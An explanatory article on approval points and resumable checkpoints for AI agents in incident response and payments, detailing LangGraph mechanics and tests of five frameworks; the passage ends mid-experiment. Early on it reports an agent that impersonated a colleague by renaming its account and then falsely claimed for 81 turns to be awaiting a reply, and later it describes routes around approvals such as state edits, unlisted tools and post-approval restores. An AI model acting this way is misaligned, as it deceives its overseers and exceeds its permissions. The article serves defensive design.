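# Human approval and resumable checkpoints for AI agents in incident response and finance

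## Approval points, checkpoints and the actions they govern

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing steps and calling software tools, for example to search a log, query a database, send an email or submit a payment. Companies use agents to repair failing computer systems and to prepare payments, trades and credit decisions. A mistake can take a service offline or send money to the wrong account, so developers often add two controls. The agent stops before certain actions until a person approves them, and the software saves the agent's progress so that the task can continue later or go back to an earlier point.

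A run is one execution of a task from start to finish, including pauses. An approval point is a place in a run where an action waits until a person approves, edits or rejects it. A checkpoint is a saved record of the run's state (the conversation so far, tool results and the next step) from which the run can continue. A side effect is a change outside the agent's own state, such as a payment or a deleted database.

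A long run may have very few side effects, but those few can decide its outcome. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. The agent, which had administrator rights in the company chat, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. An approval point would have been useful before each of them. Returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint would not have restored the account's original name.

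### Two example workflows

In a hypothetical incident, a web shop starts returning errors at two in the morning. An agent reads the error logs, finds that the database has run out of connections, and proposes restarting it. A restart would cut off every order in progress, so the agent has to wait for the on-call engineer to approve it.

In the payment workflow, an agent receives a supplier's invoice for $48,000. It compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, finds that the amounts agree, and proposes a payment. A finance manager has to approve the payment before the agent sends the instruction to the bank. Banks apply a similar rule, known as maker-checker, to their staff. The person who enters a transaction may not approve it.

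### Why an approval needs a checkpoint

A finance manager may answer fifteen hours after the agent asks for approval. By then, the program running the agent may have stopped because the server restarted or somebody installed a new version. The software therefore saves the run's state to a checkpoint and lets the program end. When the answer arrives, a new program, perhaps on another machine, resumes the run by loading the checkpoint and continuing from there.

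LangGraph, a framework for building agents, saves the state at an approval point and then waits indefinitely for a person's answer, according to the documentation from LangChain, the company behind it. The developer gives each run an identifier, and the answer must arrive with the same one, since a new identifier starts an empty run. For production use, LangChain recommends durable storage, such as a database. If a checkpoint exists only in the program's memory, both it and the pending approval are lost when the program stops.

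The checkpoint preserves the run, but outside conditions can change while the request waits. A colleague may pay the same invoice by hand, or the engineer may fix the database from a laptop and forget to reject the restart. LangChain therefore advises developers to recheck outside facts such as prices, stock and policies after a long pause, before the action goes ahead.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

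Restoring a run returns it to an earlier checkpoint, either after a crash or because somebody noticed a mistake. The agent's next steps form a new branch, which is one path of the run. Branches can also run in parallel, as when the repair agent investigates both the database and the network. A fork is a branch that someone deliberately starts from an earlier checkpoint, often after changing something. For example, the engineer might return the repair agent to a point before it identified the database as the cause, then tell it to examine the network first. According to LangChain, a fork in LangGraph leaves the original history intact, and every step after the checkpoint runs again, including requests to outside services.

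What a checkpoint restores depends on the product. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* describes checkpoints that cover only the file changes its agent makes through three named editing tools, so they don't restore a remote database. According to its documentation, Google's Agent Development Kit restores the state of the current session but not the state that an application or a user shares across sessions, and the developer is responsible for external systems.

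Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can fail to fix an error even when the error lies entirely within the agent. Wang and colleagues used a language model to assess 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, and judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it. No human has yet checked the model's judgements. Almost none of the runs touched a shared or third-party system, so these were the easier cases, with little outside the agent to repair.

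### The output commit problem

Computer scientists studied the problem of actions that cannot be undone long before anyone built agents on language models. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) reviews how a group of communicating programs can recover from a crash by returning to saved checkpoints. Rolling back the programs does not reverse their effects on the outside world. A printer cannot take back a printed character, and a cash machine cannot recover the money it has handed to a customer.

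Suppose a program saves a checkpoint at step 5, tells a cash machine to pay out at step 8, and crashes at step 9. Recovery returns the program to its state at step 5, which has no record of the payout, although the customer has left with the money. To avoid this, the system must ensure before it releases any output that it can recover the state from which it sent that output, whatever fails afterwards, a requirement known as the output commit problem.

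One solution is to save a checkpoint before each output. Another is to log every unpredictable event since the last checkpoint, such as an incoming message, and replay the events in their original order after a crash. Replay relies on the program being deterministic between those events, so that the same starting state and events always lead to the same output. Both methods delay the output until the checkpoint or log is safely stored.

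That assumption is harder to meet with an agent, because each reply from the language model is an unpredictable event. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) connects the limits of agent checkpoints to the output commit problem and adds that a restored agent may write a slightly different request the second time. An idempotency key, which lets the receiver recognise a repeated request, gives no protection if the agent creates a new key for the repeat.

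### Why the final branch is a poor record

Here is the payment workflow after one crash and one restore:

```
Checkpoint A: invoice matched, payment not yet sent
  |
  +-- Branch 1 (abandoned)
  |     manager approves -> bank pays $48,000 -> program crashes
  |
  +-- Branch 2 (final)
        manager approves -> bank pays $48,000 -> run ends: "invoice paid"
```

Branch 2 looks correct on its own, with one invoice, one approval and one payment, but the supplier has received $96,000 in total because the abandoned branch also made a payment. In the repair workflow, the agent might delete old tables to free disk space before the engineer returns it to an earlier checkpoint and has it try a different approach. The final branch would then end with a healthy web shop and no mention of the missing tables.

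Asking the agent what happened may not help. After a rewind in Google's kit, the log keeps the abandoned requests for debugging and audit, but the software leaves them out of what it sends to the model next. The model's account of the run can then match everything it was sent and still be wrong. An audit trail is the record of what the agent proposed, who approved it and what the software executed. To be useful here, it has to include abandoned branches and evidence from the receiving side, such as the bank's confirmation of each payment.

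### Four classes of action

How much a restore can reverse depends on what the agent did before it. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts actions into four classes by their effect on the world. It calls the harmless class "idempotent", but "read-only" is clearer because "idempotent" elsewhere describes an action that has no further effect when repeated.

| Class | How to put a mistake right | Repair workflow | Payment workflow |
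|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | Nothing to put right | Read the error logs | Look up the purchase order |
| Reversible | An exact inverse exists | Raise a connection limit, then lower it | Mark the invoice "matched", then clear the mark |
| Compensable | A further action offsets the effect, at a cost | Restart the database, then rerun the jobs it interrupted | Email the supplier a wrong payment date, then send a correction |
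| Irreversible | No remedy, or only at a prohibitive cost | Delete the only copy of a table | Settle the $48,000 payment |

Zhai and colleagues use these definitions to derive the effects of changing an agent's instructions in the middle of a run. If the new instruction conflicts with a reversible action, the agent has to undo that action, which is usually a small burden. If it conflicts with a compensable action, some loss is unavoidable, however well the agent plans. If it conflicts with an irreversible action, the agent cannot satisfy the instruction in full. The proof does little more than restate the definitions, but the result is useful in practice. A better model cannot reduce these effects once the action has happened, but better tools can, such as a payment service with a cancel function or a workflow that leaves the irreversible step until last.

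The same paper proposes a measure called the reversibility ratio, ρ, which is the share of the tools available for a task that are read-only or reversible. A payment agent with the four tools in the table's last column scores 2/4, or 0.5. Adding sixteen lookup tools raises its score to 18/20, or 0.9, but the payment tool is just as dangerous as before, so the ratio should not be read as a level of risk.

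The two actions that most need approval are also the hardest to classify. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) adds a fifth class, "hard to recover", between compensable and irreversible, for effects that take another person or open-ended effort to repair. It includes changes to a system's availability, which would move the database restart up a class. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades the release of funds as irreversible but a trade inside its cancellation window as partially reversible. An honest supplier may well compensate for a duplicate payment by refunding it, but a fraudster will not. Since the agent's call to the bank is identical in both cases, treating settlement as irreversible seems the safer default.

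The term "reversible" also needs care, since Waghmare and Sufi say exact restoration requires a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to write that state back without another person's help, and no outsider having seen, received or acted on the change. Clearing the "matched" mark on an invoice meets the last condition only if no other system has already read the mark and acted on it.

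In their file experiments, someone else edited a file after the agent had. Restoring a snapshot of the whole file erased that person's work in all eight test cases. A more careful procedure, which compared the versions, kept the later work in all eight, but in the four where both edits fell on the same line, it left the agent's edit in place for a person to sort out. These small tests were chosen to probe specific claims about recovery, and they don't measure how often the problem occurs in practice.

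People also disagree about which class an action belongs in. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools from the scheme's own draft list and gave 148 ratings, of which 75 matched the list and 67 were stricter. He mostly approved ratings that an AI system had suggested, so these figures don't measure the list's error rate. They do suggest that a class label is a judgement about one deployment and is open to dispute. Software can at least make the doubt visible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, in which a rollback window marks the effects it cannot offset so that people don't assume "undo" covers everything.

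### Four questions for every case

Four questions make it possible to compare very different systems:

1. Did the system stop the right action?
2. Did the person understand it?
3. Did exactly the approved action execute, once?
4. Can anybody prove it afterwards?

Stopping the right action depends partly on how actions are classified, and a simple split between reads and writes misses some harmful ones. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to recorded runs, in 29 of which they could tie a successful attack to a particular action. A rule that required approval for every write would have stopped 18 of those actions. A rule that also treated web requests as a possible leak once the agent had read data would have stopped all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have made 1,904 approval requests, nine more than the first rule. The whole gain comes from treating web requests this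 way, and the test involved no live agent or human approver. Even so, the result is a good reason to check where a "read-only" request goes and what it carries.

It is harder to establish that an approver understood an action than that they clicked to approve it. An engineer who sees only "Restart database?" cannot weigh the orders that the restart will cut off. Wang and colleagues cite a controlled study of 36 people who oversaw a coding agent. The participants were confident while they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence specific to the agent's work.

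An action can change between approval and execution. If the manager approves a payment of $48,000 to one account and the agent then changes the account number, the manager hasn't approved the payment the agent makes. The agent can also pay twice if the bank makes the payment but its confirmation gets lost, and the agent assumes the payment failed.

Proving that an agent did only what was approved requires connecting the approval and execution records. Zheng and colleagues describe an attack in which a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and an employee then restores the agent to the moment after the approval and uses it to delete another customer's data. The approval log looks correct, and the discrepancy appears only when somebody compares it with the execution log. For the $48,000 invoice, the equivalent check would match the manager's approval, including the payee and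 amount, against every payment the bank confirmed, even those made on an execution branch that is missing from the agent's restored state.

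## LangGraph: pausing a payment for approval and resuming it

LangGraph represents an agent's work as a graph. Each step is a node, an ordinary Python function that might call a language model, look up a purchase order or send a payment. All the nodes share one record called the state, which for the $48,000 invoice could hold the payee, the account number, the amount and the manager's answer. A node reads the state and returns any fields that have changed. Edges connect the nodes and determine which one runs next. An edge can depend on the state, so the graph can send the payment to the bank if the manager approves it and end the run if the manager rejects it.

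LangGraph runs a graph in supersteps. LangChain explains that nodes running in parallel share a superstep, while nodes running one after another each have their own. The checkpointer saves the state at the end of every superstep. According to LangChain's *Checkpointers*, each checkpoint has a `thread_id`, which identifies the run, and its own `checkpoint_id`. An application can get the latest checkpoint by supplying only the `thread_id`, or a specific one by adding its `checkpoint_id`. LangGraph never saves a full checkpoint in the middle of a node, even though an approval usually pauses a node partway through.

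### From proposal to payment

The code below handles the approval and the payment. It assumes an earlier step has matched the invoice, and it leaves out the imports, the state definition and the bank connection.

```python
def approve_payment(state):
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Send this payment?",
                        "payment": state["payment"]})
    return {"approved": answer is True}

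def send_payment(state):
    return {"receipt": bank.pay(state["payment"])}

def next_step(state):
    return "send_payment" if state["approved"] else END

builder = StateGraph(PaymentState)
builder.add_node("approve_payment", approve_payment)
builder.add_node("send_payment", send_payment)
builder.add_edge(START, "approve_payment")
builder.add_conditional_edges("approve_payment", next_step)
graph = builder.compile(checkpointer=database_checkpointer)

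config = {"configurable": {"thread_id": "invoice-1042"}}
graph.invoke({"payment": proposed_payment}, config)  # pauses for approval
graph.invoke(Command(resume=True), config)           # next day: approved
```

The mechanism, as LangChain's *Interrupts* describes it, works like this:

1. The first `invoke` puts the proposed payment into the state, and LangGraph starts `approve_payment`.
2. `interrupt()` raises an exception, the signal Python normally uses to abandon a piece of code after an error. LangGraph catches it, saves the state and hands the question and the payment details back to the application.
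3. The application shows them to the finance manager. The program that ran the graph can now end.
4. The manager approves the next day, and the application calls `invoke` again with `Command(resume=True)` and the same `thread_id`.
5. LangGraph loads the checkpoint and runs `approve_payment` again. This time `interrupt()` returns `True` instead of stopping the node.
6. The node records the approval, the edge leads to `send_payment`, and the bank's receipt goes into the state.

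The finished run has four checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Saved state | Next node |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Empty | Start of the graph |
| 2 | Proposed payment, with the manager's question attached | `approve_payment` |
| 3 | Proposed payment and approval | `send_payment` |
| 4 | Proposed payment, approval and bank receipt | None |

The first function checks for `is True` because LangGraph, by default, accepts any answer the application sends. The approval example in LangChain's documentation tests only whether the answer counts as true, and Python counts any non-empty text as true, so the text "no" would approve the request. From version 1.2.12, a developer can attach a schema that describes a valid answer. If the schema is written as a Python type, LangGraph rejects an answer that doesn't fit and keeps the request open. LangGraph passes a plain JSON schema to the approval screen without enforcing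 it.

The manager's approval also applies to whatever version of the graph the company has installed when the run resumes. If a colleague replaces `send_payment` overnight, the new version makes the payment. If the colleague renames the node the paused run was about to enter, the resume fails because LangGraph looks the node up by name.

LangGraph's durability setting controls when it writes checkpoints. In "exit" mode it writes them only when the run pauses, finishes or fails with an error. If the server crashed just after the bank paid, the database would still show checkpoint 2, with the manager's question unanswered. In "async" mode LangGraph writes each checkpoint while the next step runs, which leaves a small risk of losing one. In "sync" mode it finishes writing before the next step starts, so the approval is in the database before anything reaches the bank. This mode is the sensible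 choice for payments and follows the old advice to save a checkpoint before each output. Even in this mode, if the server crashed after the bank paid but before `send_payment` finished, a resumed run would start that node again and might repeat the payment.

### A resumed node starts again from its first line

It is easy to assume that a resumed run continues from the line containing `interrupt()`. LangChain's own description encourages this, since it says that execution stops at the exact point of the call. The same documentation is explicit, however, that the whole node starts again from its first line when the answer arrives. Suppose a developer adds an email to let the manager know about the request:

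```python
def approve_payment(state):
    email.send(MANAGER, "A payment is waiting for you")  # sent twice
    answer = interrupt({"question": "Send this payment?",
                        "payment": state["payment"]})
    return {"approved": answer is True}
```

The manager gets one email when the node first runs and another after approving the payment. If the same node then asked a director for a second approval, the manager would get three emails. A payment made before the interrupt would also be repeated, which is more serious than an extra email.

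Calling a language model before the interrupt in `approve_payment` is risky because the call runs again on resume. If the model drafted the payment there, the second draft might have a different amount or account number, and the manager's approval of the first draft would apply to the second. The code above avoids this because an earlier step saves the proposed payment in the state.

LangChain's two main remedies are to move the side effect after the interrupt, so that it runs only after the answer arrives, and to put it in a separate node. An email asking for approval can't move after the interrupt, because the manager needs it before answering. It can go in a `notify_manager` node placed before `approve_payment`, since LangGraph saves a checkpoint when that node finishes and does not run it again on resume. The developer can also keep the email in the same node but wrap it in a task, a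 unit of work whose result LangGraph saves separately. LangChain says that on resume the software retrieves the saved result instead of repeating the work. If the program crashes after sending the email but before saving that result, the manager will still get a second copy.

Restarting the node can also attach an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to the interrupts in a node by position. Suppose a node shows "Is this supplier genuine?" only for new suppliers, and then shows "Send this payment?" While the first question is waiting for a manager, a colleague marks the supplier as known. The manager then confirms that the supplier is genuine, but the restarted node skips that question, and LangGraph applies the "yes" to "Send this payment?" LangChain tells developers to keep interrupts in the same order every time and never to skip one conditionally, but it is safer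 still to put only one question in each node.

Error handling can prevent the pause. `interrupt()` works by raising an exception, so a handler that catches all exceptions will catch the interrupt too. The exception then never reaches LangGraph, and the node continues without an answer.

### Where to put the approval point

A developer can put an approval point before a node, inside it or on the tools that the model calls.

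| Placement | What triggers the pause | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause before a node | The run reaches that node | The decision itself, because the application resumes the run without passing an answer |
| Interrupt inside a node | A condition in the code, such as an amount above $10,000 | Payments that another node sends |
| Rule on a tool | The model calls a tool on a list | Tools missing from the list, and code that contacts the bank directly |

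LangChain recommends fixed pauses for debugging and advises against them for approvals. The application resumes the run by passing an empty value, so the graph gets no "yes" or "no" to act on. To reject the payment, someone has to edit the state or leave the run unfinished. An application can also set these pauses each time it starts the graph, but another program that starts the same graph without them will run it without pausing.

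An interrupt inside a node can show the manager the relevant details and pause only for risky payments. The node can then choose the next node by returning a `Command`, but any fixed edge from the first node stays active. If the manager rejects an invoice and the node returns a `Command` leading to `cancel`, but a fixed edge also leads to `send_payment`, LangGraph runs both nodes and pays the rejected invoice.

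Tool rules suit agents in which the model chooses its own steps. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* describes software that checks every tool call the model proposes and pauses if the tool is on a list. The manager can approve the call, edit it (for example, to correct the account number) or reject it with a reason. A fourth option, "respond", is meant for tools that ask a person a question. It skips the tool and gives the model the manager's message as though it were the tool's result. If a manager used it on a payment tool to write "not this month", the model would receive a successful result even though no payment had been made. The simplest setting allows all four options, so for payments the developer should list the permitted ones.

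The developer can attach a condition to a tool rule, but the software checks that condition again when the run resumes. Suppose the rule pauses payments above a limit in the company's settings, and somebody raises the limit from $10,000 to $50,000 while the $48,000 request is waiting. If the manager then rejects the payment, the software ignores the rejection and sends the money when the run resumes, because the amount is now below the limit. LangChain warns about this behaviour and tells developers to write conditions that always give the same result for the same call, which rules out conditions that read a changeable setting.

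Conditions for pausing can also be too simple. One of LangChain's examples pauses any database query that doesn't begin with `SELECT`, the command for reading data. If the tool accepts several commands in one request, `SELECT 1; DELETE FROM orders` deletes the orders without a pause because it begins with `SELECT`.

The most serious gap is that an agent may be able to trigger an action that needs approval through a tool that has no approval rule. According to LangChain's *HumanInTheLoopMiddleware*, a tool with no listed rule runs without approval by default. For example, a payment agent might have a rule for `send_payment` but none for a tool that updates the accounts database. If a nightly program pays every invoice marked "ready", the agent can mark the $48,000 invoice "ready", and the money will be sent without anyone seeing an approval request. Each tool added later could create another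 such gap unless someone remembers to add a rule for it.

Putting the interrupt inside the payment tool covers every place in the graph that uses the tool, but it doesn't cover the database route. A stronger design has the payment service itself refuse any payment without a valid approval, and leaves the agent and the nightly program no other way to reach the bank. LangGraph can work with such a system. LangChain advises submitting the request in one node, saving its reference number and pausing in a separate node. When the run resumes, the agent looks up the decision in the approval system and treats the resume value only as a sign that somebody has come back. If the request is still pending, the run pauses again. If the payment details change, the agent has to submit a new request. If a manager must be able to withdraw an approval immediately, the check should happen at the point of payment.

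### Several requests at once

The $48,000 payment might need the finance manager to confirm the amount and the warehouse to confirm the delivery. The developer can give each question its own node and run the two in parallel. Both nodes then call `interrupt()` in the same superstep, and the run pauses with two open requests. LangGraph gives each an identifier, which the application returns with the answer:

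```python
Command(resume={finance_request_id: True, warehouse_request_id: False})
```

People can therefore answer in any order. LangGraph also saves the result of each parallel node as it finishes, so if one crashes, those that have finished do not have to run again.

By default, tool rules match decisions to tool calls by position instead of by identifier. If the model proposes five payments in one turn, the application receives a single request listing all five and has to return five decisions in the same order. An approval screen that sorted the payments by amount and returned the decisions in that order would apply them to the wrong payments. A newer mode gives each tool call its own request and identifier. LangChain recommends this mode for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release.

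In the newer mode, an approved call can run while others are still waiting, which creates a documented risk of paying twice. If the application sends several answers together and one is invalid, the tools for the valid answers may run even though their requests still appear as pending. A manager who sees an approved payment still listed as pending could reasonably approve it again, and the tool would run a second time. LangChain advises checking all the answers before sending them together, or sending them one at a time.

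### Reading the history and forking from it

`get_state_history` returns all the saved checkpoints of a run, newest first. Each checkpoint contains the state, the name of the next node, the time, a link to the previous checkpoint and a label showing whether it came from the initial input, a normal step or a manual edit. It also includes any question that was waiting for an answer. If two checkpoints link to the same previous checkpoint, this indicates that the run split there, so you can use the links to reconstruct the branches.

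Suppose the manager notices, before answering, that the proposed payment has an old account number. A developer can start from checkpoint 2, correct the number with `update_state` and continue from the new checkpoint. LangGraph then runs `approve_payment` on the new branch, and the manager sees a new request with the corrected account number.

If the same correction were made at checkpoint 3 instead, LangGraph would go straight to `send_payment`, because that checkpoint already contains the approval. The money would go to an account number the manager had never seen. Even with no correction, continuing from checkpoint 3 runs the payment step again without a new approval request.

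The developer can also skip the approval. The `as_node` option makes LangGraph treat an edit as the output of a chosen node, and LangChain lists skipping nodes among the option's uses. Someone could take checkpoint 2, set `approved` to `True` and attribute the change to `approve_payment`. The run would then proceed to the payment. The history would label the checkpoint as a manual edit, but the state would look the same as after a genuine approval. Anyone who can call `update_state` on a live payment run can therefore in effect approve payments, so few developers should have that permission.

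Even a new answer may not have the documented effect. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026) found that version 1.2.9 stored a second answer to the same checkpoint but never used it.

### What an auditor can learn from the history

For an invoice that followed the normal path, the history gives an auditor useful evidence of what happened inside the agent's software: the proposed payment, the data sent for approval, the recorded answer, the order of the steps and the receipt that `send_payment` returned. It can also reveal manual edits and forks. The history may be less detailed if the developer has put the approval in a subgraph, a smaller graph that runs as one node of a larger one, because by default the main history has only one checkpoint for the whole subgraph.

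The history doesn't prove who approved the payment. `Command(resume=True)` contains the answer but not the identity of whoever sent it, so any program that can reach the graph and knows the `thread_id` can send it. An application can add the manager's name, but LangGraph will store that name without verifying it. The company needs its own login system to identify the manager and a server that records the verified identity with the decision. That server must also enforce maker-checker, because the resume call does not.

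The history also doesn't show what was on the manager's screen. It contains the data that the node passed to `interrupt()`, but the approval page may have left out the account number or cut it off on a phone. If the manager changes a payment from $48,000 to $45,000 through a tool rule, the model's original message still has the higher amount, so an auditor who reads only that message will have the wrong figure. LangChain adds a note to the tool's result explaining what ran instead, but a developer can switch that note off.

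Someone with enough access can alter or delete the records. Checkpoints are ordinary rows in a database that the company controls, and the checkpointer has a function for deleting a run's history. LangChain's recommended table layout for custom checkpointers has no signatures or other way to detect a changed row. Optional encryption hides the contents from people without the key, but it doesn't stop anyone from deleting rows. A company that needs evidence for a dispute should copy each decision to separate storage where the agent's developers cannot change it.

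Writing to a separate audit log, like sending an email, needs care when a node re-executes. In LangChain's example, code that writes a log entry before the interrupt adds a duplicate each time the node resumes. The corrected version writes the entry after the interrupt, but only if the person approved, so it doesn't log rejections. A payment log should record both approvals and rejections.

The receipt in checkpoint 4 is only what the bank's service returned to the agent's code. If the program crashes before `send_payment` finishes, the history stops at checkpoint 3 and doesn't show whether the bank made the payment.

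## Tests of how five agent frameworks resume

Other frameworks also let an agent stop for approval and continue later, but they differ in whether they repeat finished work. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run continues without repeating completed work. According to the LlamaIndex Workflows documentation, code before a wait runs again, so developers have to make it safe to repeat. LangGraph saves the results of completed tasks and reuses them. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one framework to another gets no error message about this difference.

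In August 2026 Khan, an independent researcher, published a preprint that proposes a common set of requirements and tests five frameworks against them.

### Six requirements for resuming a run

| Property | Requirement | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | A recovered run continues from the last saved state | The agent saved the matched invoice before a crash, so it continues with that invoice and not from an empty state |
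| Effect exactly-once | Each side effect happens at most once on a branch | The bank pays and the server crashes. The resumed run does not pay again |
| Fork determinism | A deliberate fork follows the answer given on that fork | The manager approved on the first branch. A developer forks the run and answers "reject", and the new branch makes no payment |
| Checkpoint validity | The software refuses to save a state that breaks the declared format | The account number is missing, so the software reports an error and saves nothing |
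| Consume-once | A request accepts one answer, and a repeat of that answer has no effect | The manager's browser sends "approve" twice, and the agent pays once |
| Recovery determinism | Identical saved records always lead to the same decision about what to skip or repeat | Two servers load identical copies of a crashed run. Both skip the payment step, or both repeat it |

Under these rules, a framework may rerun old code if it takes the result of every earlier side effect from the saved record. "Exactly-once" in the table means "at most once", so a framework that never resumed anything would pass all six tests. Khan therefore separately requires that a run eventually finish.

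The exactly-once rule applies to each branch separately. If a developer deliberately forks a payment run and the manager approves the payment on both branches, the rule allows two payments of $48,000. To prevent the second payment, a company needs another check at the payment itself, such as an idempotency key.

Consume-once has two parts, and a system can pass one while failing the other. Suppose two servers both accept the manager's approval, but the second finds a record of the payment and doesn't pay again. The supplier receives the right amount, but the software has used one approval twice, and the approval trail is wrong.

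Khan also used TLA+, a language for specifying how a system can move from one state to another, to describe a system that meets all six requirements. A program checked every reachable state of a small version with three tasks (59 distinct states) and a larger one with ten (7.4 million), and found no violation. Khan then introduced one fault at a time. Ignoring the answer on a fork broke only fork determinism, while restarting from the first task broke prefix continuation, exactly-once and consume-once. Khan used further models to show that each property can fail while the others hold, except for one half of consume-once. That half, the rule that a repeated answer causes no side effect, is exactly-once applied to the approved action, so it can't fail while exactly-once holds. These results are a reason to test the properties separately, but they come from Khan's model and can't establish how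 any real framework behaves.

### How the tests worked

The main tests don't use a language model. Each is a short Python program in which ordinary functions stand in for the agent's steps and always return the same values, so an odd result comes from the framework rather than a model's output. A typical test completes a step with a side effect, crashes during the next step, resumes the run and counts how many times the first step's side effect happened.

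The tests have to count side effects outside the framework, because the framework's own state may be wrong. The simplest tests keep a counter in the program's memory. In the tests with durable storage, each side effect also adds a row to a separate database, which survives the crash. These rows are a crude substitute for bank payments, but they are enough to show whether the framework ran the payment step twice.

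Most of the crashes are Python errors raised at a chosen point. A program can clean up after an error, so Khan repeated the important cases with SIGKILL, which makes the operating system stop a program immediately. The test sends the signal only after the program reaches a known point, so it doesn't depend on lucky timing.

Khan installed the current release of each framework in July 2026 and pinned the versions. Khan calls a result a violation only if the framework contradicts its own documentation or silently saves invalid data. LlamaIndex's documentation warns about repeated work, so that behavior counts as a documented difference from the six requirements rather than a violation.

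### Completed work after a crash

| Framework | Does completed work run again? | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Not after an interrupt, but it does after a crash | Ignores a different second answer, and saves invalid state without an immediate error |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Not if separate steps ask the question and handle the answer. With `wait_for_event` it does, as documented | Two restored copies each follow their own answer |
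| CrewAI 1.15.2 | Yes, against the documentation of its checkpoint feature | The final state can hide the repeat |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | No, but a run that crashes inside a step cannot resume | Resumes correctly after a crash between steps |
| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | No, even after restoring the same state twice | Rejects altered state with an error |

Khan did not test every property on every framework, so these rows don't form a ranking. The CrewAI tests, for instance, covered only the first two properties.

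Waiting for approval, such as overnight for a finance manager, was reliable in these tests. Khan killed programs in LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows and pydantic-graph while they were waiting for an answer. In all three, the pending request survived, and the approved action happened once after the answer arrived. The failures occurred when a program crashed while running a step.

In LangGraph, a completed task ran again after a crash even though its result was already in the database, which contradicts LangChain's documentation. The side-effect count was 1 at the crash and 2 after the resume, with both SQLite and PostgreSQL as storage. In one test the software saved data five times during a run, and Khan killed it after each save. Completed work ran again in all four cases in which the run had not yet finished. LangChain's advice to send an email from inside a task therefore prevents a second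 copy after an approval but, on these results, not after a crash. Saving more often would not help, because LangGraph did not use the result it had already saved.

CrewAI's result is harder to notice. In the test of its checkpoint feature, the first step adds 1 to a counter in the state and the second adds 10, so a correct run ends at 11:

| Event | Counter in CrewAI's state | Times the first side effect has happened |
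|---|---|---|
| First step finishes and CrewAI saves a checkpoint | 1 | 1 |
| Second step crashes | 1 | 1 |
| CrewAI restores the run but rebuilds the state from its initial values | 0 | 1 |
| First step runs again | 1 | 2 |
| Second step finishes | 11 | 2 |

The final state is correct, but the side effect has happened twice. An invoice would be paid twice, while the state would show one payment. An older CrewAI feature, `@persist`, also repeats the step, but it keeps the saved 1 and ends at 12, so a careful developer could at least spot the error. CrewAI's documentation contains no guarantee about repeated work for `@persist`.

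Pydantic-graph avoids a duplicate payment by not resuming. After a crash inside the second step, it would not load its own saved file. A real crash would probably happen inside a step too, because an agent spends most of its time there, waiting for a model or an outside service. Stopping is safer than paying the invoice twice, but somebody still has to check whether the bank paid and finish the job by hand.

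LlamaIndex passed every test that Khan ran on the version with separate steps. LlamaIndex's *Writing durable workflows* explains that a developer can save a run's state as ordinary data and later rebuild the run from that copy. Khan restored one copy twice, answered YES the first time and NO the second, and each run followed its own answer. The design makes this easier than in LangGraph, because the two restored runs are separate objects and don't share a history on a server. It also means the application has to track how many copies it has restored.

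### A second answer to the same approval

Khan paused a LangGraph run, noted the checkpoint, answered `True`, then went back to the same checkpoint and answered `False`. The second run still followed `True`. This happened with all three kinds of storage and all five LangGraph releases that Khan tried, from 1.0.5 to 1.2.9.

The database contained both answers. When LangGraph prepares a paused node, it first checks for an answer already stored with that checkpoint. If it finds one, it never reads the new one. Repeated requests therefore give the same result, which is useful after a network error, but it also prevents a deliberate fork from using a different answer. An auditor who found `False` in the database could wrongly conclude that the run had used it.

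Khan repeated this test with two Claude models operating a tool. In all 80 runs, the agent followed the first answer again, and the tool ran a second time with the old value. In the invoice example, a developer who goes back to an approved request to see what a rejection would have done may send the payment again.

KDKHD, who uses LangGraph's JavaScript version, described the same behaviour in a LangChain forum post, *How to time travel to before interrupt*. KDKHD went back to a checkpoint, changed the question from "What is 1 + 1" to "What is 2+2", and got the old answer. A reply suggested attaching the new answer to the interrupt's identifier, but KDKHD tried this and still got the old one. Khan found the same in Python. The reply also suggested writing the new answer into the state as if the human step had produced it. That should work for a chat, but on a payment run the same kind of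 edit lets a developer skip the approval.

LangGraph also failed the validity test. Khan declared a list of text items in the state, and a node added an empty value to it. If this happened in the last step, LangGraph saved the bad value and later returned it without an error. If it happened earlier, the next step failed, and so did the functions for reading the run's history afterwards. In a payment run, the company could then be unable to read its own approval record through LangGraph.

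### One approval, two servers

LangGraph passed the simple consume-once test, doing nothing when the same answer arrived again after the run had finished. The result was different when the two answers arrived at nearly the same time on different servers.

A company might run two copies of its payment agent behind one web address. The manager clicks "approve", the connection stalls, and the browser sends the request again. The first message goes to server A and the repeat goes to server B. The times here are only an illustration:

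```
0.0 s   Server A receives "approve" for invoice-1042
0.1 s   Server A loads the checkpoint: request pending
0.3 s   Server B receives the repeated "approve"
0.4 s   Server B loads the checkpoint: request still pending
0.5 s   Server A runs the approved step; the bank pays $48,000
0.8 s   Server B runs the approved step; the bank pays $48,000
2.0 s   Server A finishes the step and the approval counts as used
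2.3 s   Server B finishes the step
```

Each server checks whether the request is pending and gets an answer that is correct at that moment. The flaw is that a second server can check the request before the first has marked it as used. Database researchers call this a lost update, and it can occur whenever two programs read a value, act on it and write it back without one locking the other out.

Khan first tried two processes on one machine, and the approved action happened twice in all ten repetitions, with no error from either process. A larger experiment used 2, 3, 4, 8 or 16 processes, with delays of up to 25 milliseconds between their answers and two kinds of database. Khan reports a figure called saturation:

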